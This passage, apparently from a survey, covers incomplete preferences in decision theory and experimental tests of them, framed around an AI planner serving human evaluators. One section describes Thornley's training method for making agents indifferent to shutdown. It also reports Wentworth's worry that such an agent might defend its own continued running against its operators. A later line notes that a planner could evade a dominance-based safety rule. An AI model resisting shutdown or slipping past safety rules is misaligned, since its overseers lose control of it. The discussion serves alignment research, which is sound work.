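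Even if Gustafsson is right about everything, the money-pump argument shows only that the evaluators ought to have a ranking of B and S, not that they have one they have failed to report. Nor does it support any particular ranking. Someone who fixed the weight at 0.4 or 0.6 would be safe from the pump, but so would someone who fixed it at 0.1, which the evaluators have ruled out. A planner that chose a weight for them could not justify its choice by saying that it had saved them from exploitation.

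On Gustafsson's own account, to prefer one option to another is to be disposed to rank it higher if one were to compare the two, much as a calculator can add two numbers without having stored their sum. Evaluators who have never thought about B may therefore already have a preference about it. They have a gap if, on comparing B with S, they would rank neither at least as high as the other. The account doesn't settle which is true of them, so one has to ask them to find out.

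### Agents with gaps on purpose

Thornley has proposed building gaps into AI agents so that they do not resist being shut down. Theorems by Thornley and others suggest that an agent with complete preferences will nearly always care when its operators turn it off. It could be neutral only if it ranked a short life and a long life exactly equal, and then any small improvement to the long life would give it a reason to resist. If the agent instead has a gap between the two lives, a small improvement need not create a preference. Thornley's agents would have preferences between many pairs of lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. This gap is much wider than the evaluators' gap about B, since even a large improvement to a longer life would not make the agent prefer it.

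Wentworth objects that an agent following Petersen's rule might start by choosing a plan in which it keeps running, and then defend that plan against its operators. Petersen agrees that the rule alone is not enough. Thornley adds conditions that together imply that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probability of each possible lifespan. Such an agent would behave roughly like a person who was certain they could not affect their chance of dying at any moment, and who therefore made no effort to.

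To train such agents, Thornley gives them less reward when they repeatedly choose lives of the same length, and prevents them from seeing or remembering the lengths they chose before. They then earn the most reward by choosing between lengths at random. In 2025, Thornley and co-authors reported that the method worked well on simple reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. To pass the small-improvement test for a gap, the agent must also keep choosing at random after one of the lives becomes better.

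## Thought experiments about single gambles

Both subagents in Wentworth and Lorell's contract prefer an even chance of B or C to keeping A, although each thinks one of those worlds is worse than A. In a model that uses a set of utility functions, their agreement about the gamble counts as a real preference. Some philosophers think this is a mistake, and a single coin toss illustrates their objection.

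### A slightly better gamble

Caspar Hare raised a related puzzle in *Take the Sugar* (2010), which we can reproduce with the running example. Let B+ and C+ be worlds B and C with half a point added to each score. The evaluators prefer B+ to B and C+ to C, but the improvement is too small for them to rank C+ against B, or B+ against C. A planner offers two lotteries on the same toss of a fair coin.

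| | Heads | Tails | Value at w = 0.3 | Value at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | B | C | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Lottery 2 | C+ | B+ | 7.2 | 6.8 |

Lottery 2 seems better because it offers the same chances of slightly better worlds. But if the coin lands heads, Lottery 1 yields B and Lottery 2 yields C+. If it lands tails, Lottery 1 yields C and Lottery 2 yields B+. The evaluators have no preference between the two outcomes in either case, so they know before the toss that they will not prefer Lottery 2's outcome to Lottery 1's.

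Two principles conflict here. The first is stochastic dominance. One lottery stochastically dominates another if we can divide both into equally likely pieces and pair them so that each piece of the first yields an outcome at least as good as its partner's, and at least one yields a better outcome. The principle requires a rational person to prefer the dominating lottery. The paired pieces may come from different states, so we can pair Lottery 2's C+ on heads with Lottery 1's C on tails, and Lottery 2's B+ on tails with Lottery 1's B on heads. Lottery 2 therefore dominates Lottery 1.

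The usual definition is simpler and requires only that, for every outcome, the first lottery has at least as high a chance as the second of yielding something at least as good, and for some outcome a higher chance. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, reports an example of Russell's in which this definition goes wrong for preferences with gaps. Suppose a person ranks one outcome above another only if it is at least as high on both scores and higher on one. One lottery gives slightly more than a two-thirds chance of (2, 2) and otherwise (0, 0). Another gives equal chances of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). The first lottery passes the usual test, although it risks an outcome worse than anything the other could produce. It fails the pairing test because nothing in the other lottery is bad enough to pair with (0, 0).

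The opposing principle, which Francis and Gustafsson (2025) call statewise maximality in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, compares lotteries one state at a time. If one lottery's outcome is not preferred to another's in any state, a rational person need not prefer the first lottery. This principle allows the evaluators to take Lottery 1, which stochastic dominance forbids.

### Must the evaluators take the improvement?

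Hare found strong arguments both for and against being permitted to take Lottery 1. A version of oneself who could see how the coin had landed would not prefer Lottery 2, and it seems reasonable to defer to someone who has the same preferences and knows more. However, the extra half point is a reason to take Lottery 2, and there is no matching reason to take Lottery 1.

Hare also compared the two-lottery puzzle to a case in which a coin toss decides which of two prizes goes into a closed box, and you may take the box alone or with a dollar. You should obviously take the dollar. The chances of each outcome are the same in both cases, so if only chances matter, you must take the improvement in the puzzle too. Hare tentatively accepted this conclusion, which follows from prospectism because every completion ranks Lottery 2 higher.

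Bales and colleagues argue that taking Lottery 1 is permissible, and they deny that the two cases are alike. With one box, they argue, the choice is obvious because taking the dollar gives a better result however the coin landed. It would remain obvious if a die decided which prize went into the box, with one prize five times as likely as the other. But if such a die decided between the two states of Hare's puzzle, prospectism would no longer require the improved option. They conclude that the intuition about one box doesn't support prospectism, because prospectism's advice depends on the odds being exactly equal.

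The larger the gap between B and C, the closer to even the odds must be for Lottery 2 to be better. In the running example, B and C differ by at most 4.8 points at any weight, and the improvement is worth half a point. Lottery 2 is therefore better at every weight if the chance of heads is between about 45% and 55%. If the chance is one in six, the two lotteries are incomparable. This range seems reasonable, because at uneven odds the lotteries differ in which world they are likely to produce, and the evaluators cannot rank the worlds.

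Bales and colleagues challenge the argument about reasons with the case of someone who has lost everything in a fire. A charity has tossed a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop. It has added a dollar to the right-hand box and, if the coin landed heads, a suit to each box. On heads, the left-hand box contains the casual voucher and a suit, which this person values far above any other combination. The left-hand box is therefore clearly the better choice, even though each voucher and the suit, considered separately, are as likely to be in one box as in the other, and only the right-hand box has the dollar.

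This case shows that we cannot always count up reasons item by item, since a suit may be worth more alongside one voucher than the other. It is not a counterexample to stochastic dominance, because the right-hand box has no outcome good enough to pair with the casual voucher and suit. It also does not affect Lottery 2, where the extra half point is worth the same in either world.

### Knowing that an option will not turn out worse

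Ryan Doody (2019), in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, doubts the usual arguments for the statewise permission but rejects prospectism anyway. Miriam Schoenfield, for example, argues for the permission on the grounds that decision theory should help us get valuable outcomes, so it should not forbid an option when we know that the alternative won't turn out better. Doody replies on Hare's behalf that rationality may instead be about having something to say for one's choice. Someone who takes Lottery 2 can cite the half point, but anything that can be said for Lottery 1 applies equally to Lottery 2.

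Doody then changes the case so that there is also an argument for the other side. A coin toss has decided which of two boxes holds a voucher for a ski holiday and which holds one for a beach holiday. The larger box also contains a dollar. You may pay ten cents for the larger box, or roll a die for free and get the smaller box on one face and the larger on the other five. Prospectism requires you to pay, because a sure 90 cents is worth more than a five-sixths chance of a dollar. But rolling never gives you a result you like less than the one paying would have given you, and five times in six it gives you the same holiday and ten cents more. Doody thinks it must be permissible to choose an option that is never worse and sometimes better.

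The case is awkward for prospectism but does not refute stochastic dominance, which doesn't rank these two options. Doody's general principle, however, does conflict with stochastic dominance. Suppose one gamble yields B+, C and B in three equally likely states, and another yields B, B+ and C. The first is better in the first state, and the evaluators have no preference in the other two. Suppose also that both scores of every outcome of the second gamble then rise by a tenth of a point. The first gamble is still better in the first state and not worse in the others, so Doody's principle permits it. But the second now offers the same chances of slightly better worlds, so stochastic dominance forbids taking the first.

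Doody admits that the alternatives also have drawbacks. Suppose we accept Hare's verdict when there is no reason to take the unimproved option, but allow either choice when there is one. Then making the smaller box worse can make it permissible to take. Someone who must take the larger box when the smaller contains an extra dollar may be free to take the smaller if we replace that dollar with a lottery ticket worth less than a dollar to them, because the ticket might win a million.

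Francis and Gustafsson side with stochastic dominance. They reply to the argument from deference with two bets on a coin toss that differ only in whether heads or tails pays the larger sum. You know that you will prefer one of the bets once you learn how the coin landed, but before the toss you should be indifferent. Similarly, you may know that either betting on heads or betting on tails will turn out better than not betting, yet it may be wise not to bet. So we can't adopt every attitude that we know our informed selves will have, and defenders of deference need to explain why we should defer to a lack of preference in particular.

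A gamble can be better even if it never yields a preferred outcome. Someone who cannot choose between being a lawyer and being a poet still has reasons on each side, money for the law and fulfilment for poetry. These reasons still apply in the sweetened gamble. Over the two states together, the gambles do equally well on fulfilment, and the one with the higher salaries does better on money. In the running example, Lottery 2 has average scores of 6.5 and 7.5, against 6 and 7 for Lottery 1, so it does better on both things the evaluators care about.

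### Swapping heads and tails

Francis and Gustafsson add a direct argument for taking the improvement. They introduce a third world, D, which scores 0 for both self-direction and freedom from suffering. The evaluators can easily compare D with B and with C. It seems they should not care whether a coin gives them B on heads and D on tails or the reverse, since nothing about these gambles is hard to evaluate. The same goes for C and D. Francis and Gustafsson then consider four gambles over three equally likely states.

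| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | C | D |
| 2 | D | C | B |
| 3 | C | D | B |
| 4 | C | B | D |

Each gamble swaps D with another world between two states of the previous gamble and leaves the other state unchanged. If states with the same outcome make no difference to a comparison (the sure-thing principle), the evaluators must be indifferent at each step. By transitivity, gamble 1 is as good as gamble 4. Both yield D in the third state, so the evaluators must also be indifferent between getting B in state 1 and C in state 2, and getting C in state 1 and B in state 2.

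They should therefore be indifferent between Lottery 1 and a gamble that yields C on heads and B on tails. Lottery 2 is better than that gamble in both states, so it is better than Lottery 1.

A defender of statewise maximality could reject the sure-thing principle, which resembles independence. But the statewise rule also has trouble with easier cases, as Lederman (2023) shows in *Of marbles and matchsticks*. Mira collects marbles and matchsticks. She values each extra marble as much as the last, and likewise each extra matchstick, and she is risk-neutral. In one game she loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails, so the game is worth nothing to her on average. In another she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails, so it is worth one marble on average. Mira should prefer the marble game. But suppose she cannot rank trading two marbles for four matchsticks, or four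 matchsticks for four marbles, against the status quo. Then she has no preference between the two games' results on heads or on tails, and statewise maximality permits her to choose the matchstick game. The case for taking Lottery 2 is therefore strong, and the planner should offer it instead of Lottery 1.

### Preferring a gamble but none of its prizes

Lottery 1 is the coin toss M, which is worth more than A at every weight, although the evaluators prefer neither B nor C to A. This violates what Lederman calls negative dominance, the principle that someone prefers one lottery to another only if they prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second.

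Negative dominance is weaker than statewise maximality. It does not depend on which outcome occurs in which state, so it does not apply to Hare's puzzle, where C+ is preferred to C. Someone can therefore insist on taking Lottery 2 over Lottery 1 and still refuse to give up A for M. If preferences are complete, negative dominance amounts to the harmless rule that a lottery is at least as good as another if its worst outcome is at least as good as the other's best.

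Lederman describes a person who would be glad to gain one apple and one orange, but has no ranking between what they have now and a trade that gains four of one fruit and loses two of the other. Someone offers them a coin flip. On heads they gain four apples and lose two oranges, and on tails they gain four oranges and lose two apples. The average result is a gain of one apple and one orange, which they would welcome, but the flip will give them one of the two trades, and they prefer neither to what they have.

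If this were the whole conflict, Lederman would blame the use of averages, because they don't reflect how the goods are combined. A coin toss between gaining four of each fruit and losing two of each has the same average as the toss between the trades, but it is a very different gamble. Suppose instead that we use averages only when the outcomes differ in one kind of fruit. Then, for anyone who values each extra apple equally and is neutral about risk, a coin toss between winning and losing four apples is exactly as good as no change. Lederman shows that, given independence, even this limited use of averages leads back to the conflict. In the table, the first number is the change in apples and the second is the change in oranges, and all the outcomes of a lottery are equally likely.

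| Lottery | Compared with no change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), (−4, 0) | equally good | the average change in apples is zero |
| (0, 4), (0, −4) | equally good | the average change in oranges is zero |
| (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4), (0, −4) | equally good | independence, mixing the two lotteries above |
| (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4), (4, −4) | better | two outcomes now include four more pieces of fruit |
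| (4, −2), (−2, 4) | better | averages and independence |

The last step regroups the four outcomes. Two of them, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), include the same gain in oranges, so an even chance of each is as good as their average, (−2, 4). The other two include the same gain in apples and average (4, −2). By independence, we can replace each pair with its average. This gives the original coin toss between the trades, which must therefore be better than no change. That contradicts negative dominance, because neither trade is preferred to no change.

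So the following cannot all be true of one person:

- more of either fruit is better
- lotteries that vary in one fruit are as good as their averages
- independence
- negative dominance
- both trades are incomparable with no change

The proof also works for people who accept some trade-offs. If we read the apples as points of self-direction and the oranges as points of freedom from suffering, the evaluators in the running example have the gaps in preference that the proof requires. A change of (4, −2) is worth −0.2 at w = 0.3 and 2.2 at w = 0.7, while a change of (−2, 4) is worth 2.2 at w = 0.3 and −0.2 at w = 0.7. Lederman also proves versions for people who are averse to risk or who care less about each extra apple.

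One response is to deny that both trades can be incomparable with no change if the point halfway between them is clearly better than no change. But a person who treats the two goods alike and cannot rank one trade against no change cannot rank the other either, and it would be odd to call that irrational.

### Lederman's theory without independence

Lederman develops a theory that keeps negative dominance and restricts independence. If a person can rank all the possible outcomes of a lottery against one another, the lottery is exactly as good as its average. Otherwise the person compares lotteries by stochastic dominance and by what these rules imply through transitivity. Independence holds only among lotteries whose outcomes are all comparable.

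Lederman proves that the theory is consistent when a person ranks outcomes only if one has at least as much of both goods. The result carries over to the evaluators if we give each world two new scores, its values at w = 0.3 and w = 0.7. One world is at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high on both. On this theory, the evaluators must still prefer Lottery 2 to Lottery 1, but they do not rank M against A.

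The theory violates independence in a strange way. Winning or losing four apples on a coin toss is as good as no change, and so is the same bet with oranges, but a coin toss to decide which bet to play is not. Lederman admits that a desire for security against a bad result, the usual reason people violate independence in familiar experiments, does not explain this case. Nobody has found another explanation, or a simple formula for ranking lotteries under the theory. Lederman is not fully satisfied with either option and also considers whether the puzzle shows that rational preferences must be complete.

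Francis and Gustafsson reject negative dominance instead. Suppose a job offer comes with a choice between a sure package of $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday and a gamble with equal chances of $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. On average, the gamble offers $150,000 and 30 days, which is less of both. Someone who values money and holidays linearly would presumably prefer the sure package, even if they could not rank it against either of the gamble's possible outcomes, but negative dominance rules out that preference.

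This is a persuasive counterexample, but it is easier to accept than the preference for M. The plain offer is certain and balanced, so someone who dislikes risk or extremes has further reasons to choose it. By choosing M, the evaluators would give up a certain and balanced world for a gamble between extremes. A closer parallel to the job offer would be an improved A with scores of 7 and 7. Most people would find it natural to prefer that world to M, but a planner that followed negative dominance could not say that they preferred it.

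### An argument that there are no gaps

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar* (later retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*), use negative dominance to argue against incomparability itself. They replace independence with a principle about what is good for people, so their argument should also trouble those who were willing to give up independence.

Suppose life as an artist and life as a banker are incomparable, and that an extra $1,000 a year for the artist would not change this. A coin toss will decide which lives Patricia and Paul lead.

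| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate careers | Patricia is an artist, Paul a banker | Patricia is a banker, Paul an artist |
| Shared careers | both are artists, and Patricia earns $1,000 more | both are bankers |

Under either plan, Patricia and Paul each have an even chance of each career. With shared careers, Patricia also gets the money if she becomes an artist. That plan is therefore better for her and just as good for Paul, which implies that it is better overall, given a principle called Personal Good. In general, if each person is as likely to exist under one lottery as under another, the first is better when it gives some people a stochastically better prospect and everyone else a prospect at least as good.

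But two artists are incomparable with one artist and one banker, because the outcomes differ only in one person's life, and an artist's life is incomparable with a banker's. The same is true of two bankers compared with one of each. If the extra $1,000 doesn't change this, no outcome of the shared plan is better than any outcome of the separate plan, so by negative dominance the shared plan is not better. To keep both principles, we must deny that the two lives are incomparable.

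The argument relies on three auxiliary assumptions. Richness is the assumption that lotteries of this kind exist. Under Incomparability Transmission, if two outcomes differ only in whether one person has life a or life b, and those lives are incomparable, then the outcomes are incomparable too. Under Small Improvements, if an outcome is incomparable with two others, we can make it slightly better or slightly worse for someone and it will still be incomparable with both. None of these assumptions is easy to reject, because the argument requires only one case in which they hold.

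Tarsney and colleagues extend the result. If we replace the banker's life with never being born, it counts against the view that adding a person to a population produces one that is incomparable with the original. If we replace the two people with two groups, it applies to gaps between whole societies, provided that swapping one society for the other creates a gap whatever happens elsewhere. They also show that if all outcomes are ranked, Personal Good and some further assumptions imply a ranking of every lottery with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities.

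The group version also applies to B and C, if we suppose there are two distant settlements. Under one plan, a coin toss decides which settlement becomes B and which becomes C. Under the other, a coin toss decides whether both become B or both become C, and somebody gets a small improvement. If we add up the values of the two settlements, the second plan is better at every weight. The evaluators' set of utility functions therefore satisfies Personal Good and violates negative dominance, as it did with M.

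Some people will reject Personal Good instead. Egalitarians may care about how equal people turn out to be, not only how equal their chances are. But this concern does not help much here, because the shared plan is the one that gives Patricia and Paul similar lives. One can also doubt whether a mere chance of a good life is good for anyone. Ralf Bader, who noticed the puzzle independently, has said that he would give up Personal Good.

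A reason to be wary of the whole argument is also that Personal Good and negative dominance can conflict even if every outcome has a definite total value, provided there are infinitely many possible outcomes and no limit on population size. Tarsney and colleagues describe a lottery that gives each possible person a two-thirds chance of a good life if they exist, although every state contains one more bad life than good. Swapping the good and bad lives gives everyone a worse prospect but guarantees a better total. At least one of the two principles must fail in this case, which makes it look less compelling in ordinary cases too.

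The authors think the most natural response for people who believe in incomparability is to reject negative dominance. This suits anyone who regards a gap as indeterminacy between complete rankings, because M is better than A on every one of those rankings. Those who reject negative dominance must also give up the statewise permission to take Lottery 1, because it implies a version of negative dominance, but this seems a small loss given the arguments for taking Lottery 2.

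### When every weight favours a gamble

A planner that relied on expected value under every admissible ranking would replace A with M. The philosophical case against this is not decisive, because negative dominance conflicts with both independence and a plausible principle about people's prospects. But the evaluators would be giving up a reform they understand for one of two worlds they cannot rank against it, and the calculation depends on assumptions they may not share.

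M-like gambles beat A at every weight only if the chance of B is close to even, between about 44% and 65%. A planner can guarantee this by tossing a coin. But if the planner launches a social experiment that might end in either world, and the evaluators think the chance of B could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, the gamble no longer beats A at every combination of weight and probability.

The choice of utility functions also matters. Lederman shows that a set of them can satisfy negative dominance if it is varied enough. In particular, it would include functions that assign 1 to any world that meets certain minimum scores on both counts and 0 to every other world. With minimums of 6 and 6, A is worth 1 under such a function, while B, C and M are worth 0. Someone who believes that a decent society needs some freedom and some protection from suffering holds a view rather like this. If even one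 evaluator takes that view seriously, M is no longer better than A under every function. A planner that considered only weighted averages of the scores would have missed this objection.

Adding negative dominance as a safety rule would not solve the problem, because a planner could easily evade it. The planner could change M to include a 1% chance of a world with scores of 6.1 and 6.1. That outcome is preferred to A, so negative dominance would no longer forbid the gamble, although the other 99% would be as troubling as before. A rule that every possible outcome must be better than the status quo would be harder to evade, but it would also block any plan with a small chance of a slight loss.

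Once the evaluators have agreed to gamble between B and C, the planner can safely rely on unanimous expected value to choose Lottery 2 over Lottery 1, but not to justify gambling in the first place. Before acting on M's higher expected value, the planner should ask the evaluators to compare M with A directly, with both possible worlds described in full. If they decline to rank the two, the planner should treat that as evidence about their preferences and not override it with the expected-value calculation.

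## Laboratory experiments on people who cannot rank their options

Someone who declines to rank M against A may have a gap in their preferences, but they may also think the two equally good, or be tired of the question. Economists face the same difficulty when they test the completeness axiom in the laboratory. Most choice experiments require subjects to pick an option, so subjects answer every question whether or not they have a preference. Over the past two decades, several groups have found ways to avoid this problem. They found apparent gaps even in preferences between simple gambles for small sums, but their estimates of the share of people with such gaps range from about a tenth to nearly nine-tenths.

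### Gaps, ties, mistakes and a taste for chance

An evaluator who picks B over S on Monday and S over B on Tuesday may be unable to rank the two. They may also regard them as equally good and pick haphazardly, or have a definite preference and have made a mistake on one of the days. Or they may like leaving the choice to chance. Some people would rather toss a coin between two gambles than choose either one outright, much as an investor may prefer to split money between two shares.

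Repeated choices can sometimes rule out indifference. In *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) describe a person who picks x over y half the time and x over z half the time, but always picks y over z. This is the small-improvement test applied to choice data, with B as x, A as y and S as z in the running example. They also warn against reading too much into rare exceptions. If someone picks x over y 99 times in 100, the one exception is more likely a slip or a passing mood than a sign of a tie or a gap.

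Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, had already proposed a more general test, which assumes that people choose maximal options. If two options are equally good, a person should be willing to choose either both or neither whenever both are available. So if someone would choose x but not y from one menu that contains both, and would choose y from another menu that also contains x, the two options are not equally good, and the person has a gap between them. By this test, the evaluators have a gap between B and S. Offered only those two, they would be willing to take either. If A is added, they would still take B but would no longer take S, because they prefer A to S.

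The test can show that a person cannot rank two options, but it cannot confirm that the person is indifferent between them. Gerasimou (2021) explains in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* that choices that look like indifference under this rule would look the same if the person could not compare the options. The test also requires the experimenter to know every option a subject would have been willing to take, but most experiments record only the one they took.

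Letting subjects put off choosing gives a clearer test. Suppose a person chooses only when some option is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise waits. They will take one of two equally good options, but wait if they cannot rank the two. Gerasimou shows that under this rule, a person cannot rank two options exactly when they never choose either while both are available.

People also put off choices for other reasons. *Indecision Modeling*, a 2020 study of how to represent indecision mathematically, lists several from psychology and philosophy: the options seem too alike, neither is good enough, both are attractive, or each has good and bad points. Only the last resembles the evaluators' difficulty with B and C.

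### Rewarding people for admitting that they do not know

People have no reason to answer carefully if an experimenter only asks them whether they have a preference. Paying them according to what they choose gives them a reason to choose well, but no reason to say when they cannot rank the options. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, avoided both problems by paying subjects according to preferences estimated from their answers.

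The payoff of each gamble in their experiment depended on whether the Merriam-Webster dictionary's word of the day, three days later, was a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Subjects compared 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles. They could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say that they did not know how they ranked them. An algorithm ignored the "don't know" answers and used the rest to predict what each subject would choose in a question they had not seen, and the experimenters paid the subject according to its prediction. Subjects therefore had a reason to state any preference they had and not to guess when they had none, since a guess might mislead the algorithm. The main sample was 639 Americans recruited online, who each received $5 and a one-in-ten chance of a bonus.

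About 39% of participants said at least once that they did not know, but such answers accounted for only about 3% of all comparisons. If every participant had had the same 3% chance of giving this answer in each of the 50 comparisons, about 78% would have given it at least once. The answers were therefore concentrated in a minority of participants, who gave an average of only 3.3 each.

Subjects also seem to have understood the difference between a gap and a tie. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93% called it a tie and fewer than 1% said they did not know. In the other comparisons, they tended to report ties between similar gambles and gaps between gambles with very different payments. This matters for the planner because the worlds it proposes may differ greatly from the present one and from each other.

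To find out where the gaps came from, Nielsen and Rigotti asked subjects how likely a verb was and whether they were sure of their answer. Of those who were unsure, 43% had reported a gap, compared with 36% of those who were sure. About 300 new subjects then compared the same gambles with known odds, and 37% of them still reported a gap. Unsettled beliefs therefore explain few of the gaps in this experiment. Most seem to concern taste, here how much risk the person wanted to take, and better information about the odds would not have closed them.

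The same subjects also made every comparison without the option of reporting a tie or a gap. Of these forced choices, 4.0% violated transitivity, compared with 1.7% of the strict preferences that subjects had stated freely. In 14% of cases where subjects had stated a strict preference, they chose the other gamble when forced, and 95% of subjects did this at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps that subjects were unaware of. On that reading, 98% of subjects had incomplete preferences.

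This figure is too high to be a good measure of gaps. In a few questions, one gamble paid more than the other whatever the word turned out to be, yet subjects ranked the better gamble higher only 89% of the time. Almost all people who make mistakes that often on easy questions will reverse themselves at least once in dozens of comparisons. Nielsen and Rigotti reply that more people reversed themselves on the questions where more of the others reported a gap, with a correlation of about 0.8. But people also make more mistakes when two options are nearly equal in value, which could produce the same correlation.

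The 39% may still be too low, because subjects can report only the gaps they notice. In a further treatment, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payments or wrote them as awkward sums, and the share who said at least once that they did not know rose to 76%. This shows that most people will admit to not knowing when a question is hard enough. It is weaker evidence of gaps in taste, because some subjects lacked information and others perhaps did not have the patience to do the arithmetic.

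### Paying to put off a choice

The psychologists Eldar Shafir, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky told a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopaedia, found two attractive ones and bought neither, though he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues recreated this situation with headsets. They showed subjects at the University of St Andrews all 26 menus of two or more headsets from a set of five. One group had to choose from each menu, while the other could also say "I'm not choosing now".

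At the end, the experimenters drew one of the menus at random for each subject, who then made a final choice from it. One subject in four won the headset they had chosen. A winner who had put off the choice lost £1 from a cash endowment of £7 in the first experiment, and 50p from £8 in the second. A winner who changed an earlier choice lost £4 in the first experiment and £6 in the second. Waiting therefore made sense only for subjects who did not yet know what they wanted.

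The experimenters analysed data from 154 subjects who could wait. About a third of them waited at least once, and those who did waited on nearly half of the menus they saw. In the first experiment, subjects could try on the headsets before the final choice, so waiting also gave them information. In the second, subjects could not try them on but waited about as often, so curiosity about the headsets is unlikely to be the main reason for waiting.

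Among subjects who could postpone choosing, 71% made choices with no reversals or cycles, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. Part of this difference arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would have passed the same test on the same menus. The corrected scores were 0.61 and 0.57, which reduced the difference from 14 percentage points to about 4.

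Answers to a personality questionnaire provide better evidence that forcing a choice causes inconsistency. Among subjects who had to choose, 70% of the most decisive third and 47% of the least decisive third were fully consistent. Among those who could wait, the figures were 72% and 78%. Forced choice seems to have reduced consistency only among people who find decisions difficult, as one would expect if it made them invent answers.

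There are two reasons for caution. A separate experiment with money gambles found no significant overall difference in consistency between the two groups. And in the first headset experiment, Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded 58 subjects who had put off choosing from a menu with only one headset. These subjects had nothing to compare, so they must have waited for some other reason or misunderstood the task. Some of the remaining subjects may have put off choosing from larger menus for similar reasons.

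In a later experiment at the same laboratory, Gerasimou let subjects select several items from a menu, so he could observe ties as well as gaps in their rankings. The items were pairs of gift cards for local shops, cafés and restaurants, each pair worth £20. Every subject saw 50 menus and took home a pair of cards. Half of the subjects could also put off a choice, which cost them 30p if that menu was drawn for payment.

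Gerasimou compared the choices of 273 subjects with three models. In the first, the person has complete preferences and selects all the best options. In the second, the person has gaps, meaning pairs of options they cannot rank, and selects every option that no other option is better than. In the third, the person has gaps and selects an option only if it is at least as good as all the others, and otherwise waits. According to the summary Gerasimou (2026) published with the data, one of these models fitted about 55% of subjects well. Complete preferences gave the best fit for 33% and a model with gaps for 22%. Nearly two-thirds of the subjects with gaps also showed the predicted difference between being unable to rank options and ranking them equally.

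The 22% counts only people whose choices over 50 menus closely followed one of two particular rules, so it should not be read as the share of people who have gaps in their preferences. None of the three models fitted a further 45% well, and some of these people may have had gaps but handled them in a less orderly way.

### Coin tosses and mixed bets

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, used a different sign of incomplete preferences, a willingness to let chance decide. They offered subjects €15 if a ball of their chosen colour came out of an urn. One urn held 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. The proportions in the other were known, and changed in steps of five balls from all red to all black over 21 questions. In each question, subjects could pick an urn or let a fair random device pick for them.

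Someone who assigns the unknown urn a single value can find it equal to the known urn at most once in the series. This holds even for a very cautious person who values the unknown urn by its worst case. But someone who thinks only that the chance of their colour lies between 0.4 and 0.6 cannot rank the urns when the known chance is 0.45, 0.5 or 0.55, so they may use the random device three times. About half the subjects used it more than once. When Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment, hardly anyone used the device more than once, which suggests that carelessness did not cause the repeated use.

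Subjects might still have chosen the randomising device because they liked randomising. In a follow-up that Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe, Cettolin and Riedl asked subjects to pay a small amount to use the device. Of those who used it repeatedly, half were never willing to pay and about a third always were. Cettolin and Riedl attribute the first group's behaviour to gaps in their preferences and the second group's to a liking for randomisation. If the proportions are similar across the experiments, about a quarter of all subjects had gaps of the kind Bewley described. This inference assumes that anyone who likes randomising would pay at least a little for it.

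Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, dropped that assumption. They worked out which answers a person with complete preferences could give, and counted only other answers as evidence of incomplete preferences. Subjects saw two shapes and could bet on the left one or the right one being larger. For each bet, they stated the known chance of winning the same prize that they considered equivalent, as either a single number or a range. If a randomly drawn chance fell within the range, a coin toss decided whether they got the bet or a lottery with that chance. Subjects also chose directly between the two bets, and could mix them in any proportion.

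Halevy and colleagues give the example of someone who states a range of 0.45 to 0.55 for both bets and then mixes them equally. To see why this is incompatible with complete preferences, consider a lottery with a 0.54 chance of winning. By including 0.54 in both ranges, the person has chosen a coin toss between this lottery and the left bet over the lottery itself, and likewise with the right bet. If their preferences are complete, they must regard each coin toss as at least as good as the lottery. Suppose they also like spreading their risks, so that mixing two prospects never gives them something worse than both. An equal mixture of the two coin tosses must then be at least as good as the lottery too. But this mixture yields the lottery half the time, the left bet a quarter of the time and the right bet a quarter of the time. Exactly one of the bets wins, so the overall chance of winning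 is

½ × 0.54 + ¼ = 0.52.

Anyone who wants the prize prefers a 0.54 chance of winning it to a 0.52 chance. So complete preferences of this kind cannot explain the answers, whatever the person thinks about the shapes and however much they dislike unknown odds.

Many of the subjects' choices fitted ordinary expected utility with a single probability. The rest were almost always incompatible with the standard models of caution about unknown odds, and often with the much broader class of complete preferences. Many subjects gave such answers in some rounds but not others. Halevy and colleagues regard these results as a lower bound on how common gaps are, since a person with gaps can also give answers that complete preferences would explain. The design detects only gaps in belief, because everyone would rather bet on the larger shape.

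Other recent work suggests that mixing on its own is weak evidence. Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* reports an experiment designed to separate the main explanations, which found that most mixing came from choices that vary at random. Gaps and a liking for mixtures both appeared in the data, but together explained only a small proportion of it.

### Why the estimates differ

Nielsen and Rigotti also compare their results with earlier ones. In the 1980s, Michèle Cohen, Jean-Yves Jaffray and Tanios Said let subjects answer "I do not know" when comparing a gamble with a sure sum, and about 10% showed indecision. Robin Cubitt, Daniel Navarro-Martinez and Chris Starmer (2015) let subjects say they were unsure about some of the sums on a list, and 87% did so. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva let subjects randomise at several points on such a list, and 50% to 75% did so in a way that suggested imprecise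 preferences.

| Experiment | Sign of a gap | Cost of giving it | Share of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
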